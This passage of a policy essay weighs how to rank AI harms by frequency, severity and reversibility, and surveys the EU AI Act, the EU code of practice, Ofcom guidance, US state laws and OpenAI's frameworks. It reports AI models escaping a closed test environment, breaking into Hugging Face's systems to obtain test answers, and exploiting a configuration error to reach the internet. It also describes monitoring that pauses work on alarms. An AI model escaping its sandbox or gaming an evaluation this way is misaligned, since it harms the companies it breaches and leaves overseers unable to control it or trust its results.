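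A threshold, by contrast, triggers immediate action when a harm crosses it, without any comparison of totals. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for the company's own research. OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

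Such a rule makes sense when damage can spread faster than people can meet to discuss it and when the pause is easy to end. The monitoring it requires uses, by OpenAI's estimate, about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models. The rule suits sudden incidents much better than it suits a standing list of behaviors, because C would cross a threshold for fatal harm every week and the chat service would never run.

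Whoever sets a threshold for pausing also chooses how probable the harm must be, even if they never write that probability down. If a pause would cause a loss of 10 units and the permanent harm a loss of 100, pausing is justified when the chance of harm is above 10 percent. If the permanent harm would be a loss of 10,000 units, pausing is justified above 0.1 percent. A rule that requires a pause "whenever the harm might be irreversible" sets this probability at almost zero for every harm, large or small.

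The most modest option is to rank by expected harm and use reversibility only to break ties, when two totals are too close to separate. A and C differ by a factor of two, but chance alone can move C's weekly count by that much, so a team could reasonably call them tied and start with C. If that order turns out to be wrong, the company can still write to some of the flattered users later and correct what the chatbot told them.

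"Too close" needs a careful definition. Suppose the team treats totals within a factor of ten as tied and puts the less reversible harm first. Behavior X does 64 units of reversible harm, Y does 8 units of partly reversible harm, and Z does 1 unit of permanent harm. Y ranks above X and Z ranks above Y on the tie-breaker, but X ranks above Z because its total is more than ten times larger, so the ranking is circular. Sorting totals into fixed bands prevents this, but a boundary at a million units would separate A from C, and the tie-breaker would never apply to them.

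### Where a multiplier could come from

People who propose a multiplier need a reason for choosing 3 rather than 1.5 or 30. It might correct for duration if the severity weights measure only how bad a harm is at the time, but the right correction would then depend on how long each harm lasts. Kidney damage that lasts 40 years goes on about 2,000 times as long as an illness that clears up in a week, and no single multiplier fits both that damage and a scar that fades in a year. A team that knows the durations can put them into the weights directly.

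Another possible basis for a multiplier is what people would choose for themselves. A survey could ask whether they would rather lose the use of a hand for ten years and then recover, or accept some chance of losing it forever. The answers would probably show that people dread permanence itself, as well as the additional years of loss. They would also differ between a hand, a reputation and a sum of money. Each answer would supply a severity weight for one harm that already reflects its permanence, so a general multiplier would be unnecessary.

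A third reason is that a developer may be wrong about the facts and can correct only some mistakes later. Economists have worked out how to value the ability to correct a mistake, but their work doesn't give a fixed figure either.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. Development can't be undone, so preserving the area has the additional value of letting the owner decide later, when they may know more. This holds even for an owner who cares only about the average result. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published the same year, similarly showed that planners who treat the average outcome as certain will make irreversible choices too readily.

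A developer faces this kind of choice when it decides whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone can copy published weights, so the developer can't take them back. Suppose the model has a 90 percent chance of being safe, in which case publishing does 100 units of good, and a 10 percent chance of having a flaw that will do 700 units of harm.

Publishing now: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 700 = 20

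That looks worth doing. But suppose a month of tests would show for certain whether the flaw exists, and the delay would cost 10 units of the benefit. The developer would then publish only a safe model:

Testing first: 0.9 × 90 = 81

Waiting is worth 61 units more than publishing at once, although publishing at once does more good than harm on average. Suppose instead that the developer offers the model only through its own servers, with the same benefits. If the flaw exists, the model does 60 units of harm in the month before the developer discovers the flaw and withdraws the model.

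Releasing on its own servers now: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 60 = 84

This is better than the 81 units from waiting, so the developer should release the model immediately. The flaw is as likely as before and each injury is just as bad, but the developer can act on what it learns in only one of the two cases.

Waiting is valuable only for what the developer learns from it. If the month of tests would reveal nothing, waiting would only lower the expected result from 20 units to 11. The argument therefore gives limited support for raising C's rank. In the example, the developer already knows that C contributes to five deaths a week, so waiting would teach it nothing relevant to the ranking. Arrow, Fisher and Henry were writing about decisions that the decision-maker can't reverse, and their argument gives no general reason to add weight to harms that the victim can't reverse. The argument applies much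 better to a suspected fault whose size nobody knows.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein examined how far regulators can take this idea in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He accepts that when they know little about the likelihood or size of an irreversible harm, they should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing it later. The amount should depend on the size of the possible loss and on what they expect to learn.

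Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. An hour spent reading a chatbot's compliments can't be recovered, but that loss is too small to justify stopping the service. Permanence therefore matters only when the loss is also serious. He adds that precautions can cause irreversible losses too, so a rule requiring regulators to avoid irreversible harm may support both acting and holding back.

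### Counting permanence twice

Another objection to a multiplier is that most severity weights already include permanence. If the victims of C recovered after a week of unconsciousness, nobody would give each case a weight of 100,000. Disability-adjusted life years also reflect how long a harm lasts, so multiplying them because the harm is permanent counts the same years twice.

The calculation can instead account for reversibility by using net harm, the harm that remains after any repair. Suppose a developer suspects that a new feature has a fault. The fault has a 20 percent chance of being real and, if real, would do 100 units of harm in a week. Pausing the feature for that week would do users 10 units of harm.

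- If nobody can repair any of the harm, the expected loss from carrying on is 0.2 × 100 = 20 units. The pause is worth it.
- If the developer can repair 90 percent of the harm, the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units. The pause isn't worth it.

The decision changes with reversibility, as it should, without a multiplier, and adding one can lead to a mistake. If the developer can repair 60 percent of the harm, the expected loss is 0.2 × 40 = 8 units, slightly less than the 10 units lost by pausing. A team that doubles the 8 because some of the harm is permanent gets 16 and pauses the feature. It then loses 10 units to avoid an expected loss of 8, because it counted the unrepaired harm twice.

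The calculation depends on a realistic estimate of how much harm will be repaired. A developer may be able to repair 90 percent of the harm and still fail to, because victims don't notice what happened or never come forward. If only half of that repair takes place, 55 units remain, the expected loss is 11 units, and the pause is worth it after all. The net harm should also include the expense of repair and the harm of waiting for it, since a victim who gets a full refund after three months has still spent three months without the money. A company that underestimates these losses will make too many of its harms look reversible. If a team distrusts the company's estimates, lowering the assumed rate of repair would be a better safeguard than a crude multiplier, because people can check that rate against records of past refunds and corrections.

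### What net harm leaves out

Comparing a week's pause with a week of carrying on also leaves out what the developer could learn during that week. Suppose an investigation takes a day and always gives the right answer, and both the harm and the loss from pausing build up evenly over the week. The developer could then also pause for a day while it investigates, or investigate while the feature keeps running. Either way, it would pause for the other six days only if the fault is real.

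| Plan | Expected loss if no harm is repairable | Expected loss if 60% is repairable |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on all week | 20.0 | 8.0 |
| Pause all week | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Pause for a day and investigate | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Investigate while running | 4.6 | 2.9 |

Both new plans are much better than the original two, mostly because they include investigating the fault. A team that only debated whether to multiply by 2 or 3 would have missed the best plan in both columns. Reversibility settles the smaller question of whether to keep the feature running during the investigation. If nobody can repair the harm, the developer should pause the feature first. If the developer can repair 60 percent of the harm, leaving the feature on is slightly better.

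OpenAI's pauses in 2026 gave the company this kind of time. In August, it said it had stopped one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run of that training on hold while it studied the models' behavior in smaller runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI used the time to investigate and close the gap. It could resume training afterward, so the pauses kept both choices open.

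OpenAI acknowledged that the pauses caused large expenses and delayed its research. Many experiments with Astra, its most capable model at the time, had to wait for more secure computing environments. The company moved safety and alignment work to those environments first. A pause that delays safety research can prolong the danger that prompted it.

Withdrawing a model can do harm as permanent as the harm it prevents. Suppose the chat service's medical advice also saves eight lives a week by persuading people to go to hospital who otherwise wouldn't have gone. Withdrawing the whole service for a week to stop C would save five lives but lose eight. A multiplier for irreversibility would apply equally to both groups and leave the comparison unchanged. A sudden withdrawal could also do lasting harm to users who depend on the chatbot, even if the model is later restored.

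### OpenAI's test for irremediable harm

OpenAI uses irreversibility for a different purpose, to choose which dangers get its closest attention. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's plan for handling AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable." A risk meets the last criterion if the harm would take effect at once, or if it couldn't be stopped from running its course because no feasible remedy exists.

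OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). It separated self-improvement from other kinds of autonomy partly because a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration might be impossible to remedy.

The "or" means the test covers more than irreversible harms. A sudden cyberattack could pass even if engineers later repaired all the damage. The test excludes harms that both build up slowly and are, at least in principle, reversible.

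C's deaths pass this test because they are irremediable, but the framework also requires severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. At five deaths a week, C would take nearly four years to reach even 1,000. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers harms below that level, so the framework doesn't imply that C is unimportant, but it doesn't help rank C against A either.

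The test may have mattered more for persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from the framework in this version. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the "instantaneous or irremediable" requirement was the only technical explanation he could find for the removal. He traced the requirement to Meta, whose framework OpenAI credits as a partial influence on its criteria. He also objected that a threat has to meet all five criteria to count.

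OpenAI's explanation refers to its definition of severe harm, so persuasion may have failed to meet that definition's threshold for scale instead. Mowshowitz's worry is still reasonable for harms that accumulate, because they can become permanent even if they could have been remedied at every stage. An influence campaign might shift an election over six months, and somebody could expose it and correct the false claims at any point during that time. If nobody does, a correction after the vote won't change who governs.

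The framework sets thresholds for each capability on its tracked list. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level needs them during development. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

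Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still used the same three categories and the High and Critical levels.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, defines systemic risk without requiring that the harm be irremediable. The framework covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI calls its approach to that category exploratory. The definition also includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. C could pass that threshold only if its deaths count as one incident, an issue that also arises with frequency-number curves.

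## How AI laws, standards and companies rank harms

Regulators and companies have had to choose rules while the arguments about ranking continue. Most of their rules set a threshold and require action, such as a report to an authority, for every incident that crosses it, and few produce a ranked list.

A threshold sorts incidents into two groups but doesn't rank the incidents within each group. Suppose a law requires a report whenever an AI system kills more than 50 people. An incident with 51 deaths and one with 5,000 would both be reportable, but neither a minor text error nor an incident with 50 deaths would be. A developer couldn't use this law to decide which incident in either group to deal with first.

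### The EU AI Act

*Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, in nearly the same words as the ISO/IEC guide for drafters of standards. Neither document specifies how to combine the two.

The Act is more definite about a "serious incident," which is one where an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

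- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Nothing in this list depends on how many people are harmed or how often, and a single death is enough. Only the item on infrastructure requires irreversibility, so a power cut that engineers fully repair within a day might not qualify, however many homes lost power.

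Providers of high-risk AI systems have to report serious incidents to national authorities, and the European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets similar deadlines for developers of the most capable models, according to the copy of its safety chapter on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Event | AI Act, high-risk systems | Code of practice, most capable models |
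|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are upper limits. Under the Act, a provider has to report a death as soon as it suspects its system was the cause, and the 15-day period "shall take account of the severity" of the incident. The Act gives no formula for shortening that period.

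The order of the deadlines makes more sense as a ranking by urgency than by severity, since hardly anyone thinks a stolen model is worse than a death. A failing power grid can bring down other services, and thieves can keep copying a stolen model, so an authority that learns of the incident early may be able to limit the damage. An early report can't help someone who has died, and it may take days to find out whether an AI system was involved. It could protect the next victim, but the deadline is ten days regardless of how often the behavior kills people.

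The Act puts the number of people affected ahead of the harm to each only for widespread infringements, which are roughly breaches of EU law that harm the collective interests of people in several member states. Suppose a hiring tool unlawfully marks down older applicants in four countries, and 60,000 of them miss out on an interview as a result. Its provider has two days to report this, whereas the limit is ten days if another high-risk system contributes to one person's death. The shorter deadline fits a ranking that puts the most widespread harm first, but its purpose may only be to give authorities in several countries time to coordinate. The Act also doesn't set an order for fixing the two problems.

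After reporting, the provider has to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. While investigating, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. A developer that wants to experiment with fixes for a fatal behavior therefore has a practical reason to report well before the deadline. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

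Whether a harm must be reported can depend more on the type of product than on the type of harm. For AI systems that are medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights obligations, because other EU laws cover such products. The article would therefore require a report if wrong advice from another high-risk system killed a patient, but not if the same advice came from a diagnostic device.

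#### What applies in December 2026

When the European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73, it expected the reporting duty to begin in August 2026, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026, then postponed most duties for high-risk systems, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Those duties now begin on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028, if the system is part of a regulated product such as a machine or medical device.

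Lawyers could disagree about whether the postponement also covers the reporting duty in Article 73. White & Case describes the postponement as limited to Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX, but Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for the reporting duty. The bank's reading seems more workable because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, and until they apply it is hard to say who would have to report.

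A general chatbot may never come under Article 73, because the high-risk uses it covers include hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not ordinary conversation. For the invented chat service, the rules on general-purpose models matter more. These have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can follow the Code of Practice or show in another way that they comply.

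### The EU code of practice

The code's deadlines cover incidents that have already happened. A separate part requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk before and after release. A systemic risk is one from the most capable models that could spread widely through the European market. Developers may express the estimate as a score such as "moderate," a cell in a matrix, or a range of probabilities and losses in euros. The regulator could therefore receive "unlikely, high impact" from one company and a probability distribution from another, and have no way to tell whose risk is larger.

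To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer defines tiers, mainly by what the model can do, and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. It may proceed only if every systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, then repeat the assessment.

Capability tiers suit a danger such as help with biological weapons, where a model that lacks the knowledge can't do the harm. They are much less suited to behavior C, encouraging self-harm, because any fluent chatbot can write a cruel reply to a person in crisis, and what matters is how often it does. The code lets developers use other criteria when tiers don't fit, except for four listed risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. C isn't on that list, but a developer could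 still consider it because the code gives public mental health as an example of what may be at risk. The developer would first have to decide that C is a systemic risk.

Six characteristics help with that decision. A risk is more likely to count if it

- grows with the model's capabilities
- grows with the model's reach
- can happen quickly
- can set off other risks
- is difficult or impossible to reverse
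- can do disproportionate harm through a few people or events

The list has no weights and no minimum number of characteristics. The harm from both behavior A, misleading flattery, and behavior C grows with reach. A may also lead to further bad decisions, and the deaths C causes are irreversible. Two developers could apply the list honestly and come to opposite conclusions about which behavior deserves more attention.

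#### Counting incidents

Reports of single incidents don't show a regulator how common a behavior is. The code partly makes up for this, because a company should also report any patterns its monitoring has found, including data on near misses. The company can also add similar incidents to its report on the first one, so a single report could describe one injury or 200.

Setting a deadline for each type of harm doesn't show how often incidents happen, so the Commission has had to ask companies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes its request to OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. The questions included how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

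### Platform rules in the EU and Britain

Laws about online platforms go further than incident reporting by making companies assess a whole service. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), known as the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms and search engines to assess their systemic risks at least once a year and before adding any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must take into account the risks' "severity and probability," but the article requiring it, like the AI Act, lets the company decide how to combine them.

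The law has separate rules for emergencies. The text published by the Council of the EU (2022) describes a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that can seriously threaten public security or health in the EU or a significant part of it. In a crisis, the Commission can require platforms to respond very quickly, for example by adding moderators or changing their algorithms. A few deaths a week across many countries, linked only by one chatbot, would be hard to fit into that description of a crisis.

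Ofcom, the British communications regulator, gives companies a more detailed method. Its *Risk assessment guidance and risk profiles* explains how search services and services that host users' posts should assess 18 kinds of illegal content. The company considers how likely each kind is to occur and how much impact it would have, then rates the risk as high, medium, low or negligible. This is close to a risk matrix, though the company uses its judgment as well as a table.

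Evidence of likelihood includes the number of known risk factors and the volume of users' complaints. Evidence of impact includes the severity of the harm, the number of people it could reach, and the harm to people who don't use the service, such as victims of fraud. The number of people affected can therefore raise both ratings, since a harm on a service with many users may draw more complaints and reach more people. In a formula, this would count frequency twice. It matters less in a scheme with four levels and no arithmetic, but it still favors common harms.

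Complaints would also be a poor guide to A, since users in the Claude study tended to like the conversations that could mislead them.

Two other features of the guidance give more weight to rare, severe harms. Companies have to consider how many of their users are especially likely to suffer a harm because of their age or because they belong to a vulnerable group, which could reveal harm that doesn't show up in an average over all users. And if the evidence shows potential for severe harm, Ofcom expects that the impact may be medium or high even when relatively few users could be affected. The word "may" leaves companies some discretion, so this is weaker than a rule that always ranks the most severe harm first.

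The ratings determine which of Ofcom's recommended safety measures apply to a service. Some measures are for services with a medium or high risk of one particular harm, and others are only for services with a medium or high risk of two or more harms. Counting harms this way treats a medium risk as equal to a high one. Suppose one service has a medium risk of both fraud and harassment, and another has a high risk of child abuse and a low risk of everything else. The measures that require two or more risks would apply to the first service but not the second, even if the second does more harm. Measures aimed specifically at child abuse would presumably still apply to the second.

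Ofcom consulted on an updated draft of the guidance from March 24 to April 24, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications opened consultation on Draft Updated Risk Assessment Guidance* (2026). The law firm Wiggin reports that in 2026 Ofcom expects companies to consider impact more, particularly how the size of their user base affects the number of people harmed. For a service as large as ChatGPT, this could raise the ratings of many harms to high at once. The ratings would then be accurate but of little help in deciding which harm to work on first.

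### American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents." Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three laws define the term identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, which ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

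The fourth category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to bring it out and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

These laws come closest of any here to putting the gravest harms first, and they do so by excluding all lesser harms. They don't require anyone to report flattery, however often it occurs. C's five deaths a week would meet the highest threshold, which resembles the one in OpenAI's governance framework, only if an authority treated at least 11 weeks of deaths as a single incident.

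Arnold and Llerena tested the definition on the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI had been evaluating how well its models could carry out cyberattacks in a closed environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got out, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so the three categories that require harm didn't apply.

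It is unclear whether the breach met any condition of the fourth. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or may only have used every available means to solve the task. OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking skills but, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, not an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, because the breach was far from an event that would injure many people. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the laws arguably didn't require a report.

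European law may lead to a different answer. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the same breach was reportable under the AI Act, although future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed it to the EU's AI Office. The code of practice has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches that requires neither deaths nor a link to a later catastrophe. The same event can therefore have a five-day reporting deadline in one jurisdiction and arguably not be reportable in another, without any disagreement about how much harm it did.

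Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on how much the government or the public would learn about risk from an incident. They argue that a law that covers only disasters mostly produces reports of what everybody already knows. A near miss by a powerful unreleased model could be much more informative. This would be a sensible basis for reporting but a poor one for ranking harm, because the millionth case of flattery adds almost nothing to what is known, yet the person it misleads loses as much as the first one did.

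### Company rules and public trackers

The code of practice requires each company that signs it to write its own framework, with its own tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. It also has a requirement about who should be involved, which a company can meet by having an executive who isn't responsible for research or products monitor how it manages risk. This helps protect a ranking of harmful behaviors, because a product manager whose bonus depends on the number of users has a reason to think that flattery is harmless.

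A company has to give the AI Office its full framework within five business days of approving it. It only has to publish a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may leave out commercially sensitive details. Users may therefore be unable to tell whether a company has exact severity weights or none.

Published rules can be incomplete too. OpenAI grades the harmfulness of responses on four levels, but its descriptions of them are approximate and seem to overlap, so nobody outside the company can work out C's grade from them. A is easier to grade. A compliment on a weak business plan would usually be "negligible" because even its worst likely result is mild. The levels apply to one response at a time, so the grade would be the same whether the model gave the compliment once or a million times. A developer would need to add a count of responses before using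 the grades to rank behaviors.

The order in which OpenAI discloses cases of misalignment depends on how much investigation each case needs, so it doesn't rank them by harm.

Public trackers can show how severe incidents are but not how often they happen, while a developer's usage data has the opposite gap. Readers can use the severity ratings in the MIT tracker of AI incidents to find the gravest cases or count the recorded incidents at each level. Those counts aren't the frequencies needed to estimate expected harm, because they include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. A death that leads to a lawsuit is far more likely to be recorded than slightly worse decisions by a thousand people. A developer who ranked behaviors by number of entries would partly be ranking them by how much publicity they attract.

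None of these schemes is a pure example of one of the four views, but most lean toward severity:

| Scheme | What it considers | How it combines them | What follows | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, definition of risk | Probability and severity | Not specified | Nothing by itself | Leaves the choice open |
| AI Act, reporting deadlines | Type of harm, and in one case how many countries it affects | Fixed categories | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days | Severity bands, with an exception for widespread harm |
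| Code of practice, acceptable risk | Mainly the model's capabilities | The company's own tiers, with a safety margin | Proceed, restrict or withdraw | Severity bands |
| Digital Services Act | Severity and probability | Not specified | Assessment at least yearly, with measures to reduce risk | Leaves the choice open |
| Ofcom's guidance | Likelihood, severity, reach and vulnerable users | Judgment, with a table as a guide | Recommended safety measures | Risk matrix, with an exception for severe harm |
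| State laws on critical safety incidents | Actual harm, or deception that shows catastrophic risk | Any one of four categories | Report | Gravest harms first |
| OpenAI's grades for responses | Worst-case severity and likelihood | Four levels | A grade for each response | Severity bands |
| MIT tracker | Severity of ten types of harm | Separate ratings | A public record | Severity only, with no ranking |

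Expected harm is missing from the last column. The EU's definitions of risk permit it, but the EU texts don't include the severity weights a company would need to calculate a total. Legislators may have left them out deliberately, since a law that stated how many misled users equal one death would be very hard to defend in public.

### The three behaviors under two schemes

The code's deadlines and Ofcom's ratings give quite different results for the invented chat service. Suppose the developer has signed the code and its model is capable enough for the code to apply. Ofcom's guidance covers only illegal content on certain kinds of service, so A and B would probably fall outside it, but a developer could still use its method. The ratings here are plausible, but another assessor might choose different ones.

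| Behavior | Harms per week | Code of practice | Ofcom's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (misleading flattery) | 1,000,000 | Usually no report | Medium or high: slight harm, enormous reach |
| B (wrong medical advice) | 100 | Report within 15 days, if the harm to health is serious | Medium: serious harm, few people |
| C (encouraging self-harm) | 5 | Report within 10 days | High: severe harm, very few people |

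The code puts C first, then B, then A, which is also their order by severity. The number of people harmed hardly affects what the company must report or when. If C caused 50 deaths a week instead of five, the deadline would still be ten days, and A would still need no report even if it misled everyone on the service. Because the company may combine similar incidents, the regulator could receive just two first reports, one covering about seven deaths from C and the other about 214 hospital visits from B.

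Ofcom's method takes frequency into account, so if the developer reduced A from a million cases a week to 1,000, its rating should fall to low or negligible. But at a million cases, A and C could both be rated high. The guidance has no rule for choosing between two high risks, so the developer would still have to decide how many cases of flattery are as bad as a death.

Both schemes also depend on what the company finds out. The code's reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a developer that never looks for cases of C may never have to report one. To limit this, the code requires companies to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents to them.

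A developer that reads more transcripts will still find more deaths and file more reports. If a regulator compared companies by their number of reports, the more careful company would look more dangerous. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar incentive in American law, where a company that has to disclose only what its risk assessments find may do fewer or less thorough ones. They suggest setting minimum standards for the assessments and letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports. For C, a minimum standard could specify how many conversations with people in crisis a company has to review each month. Regulators could then compare companies by the number of cases per conversation reviewed.
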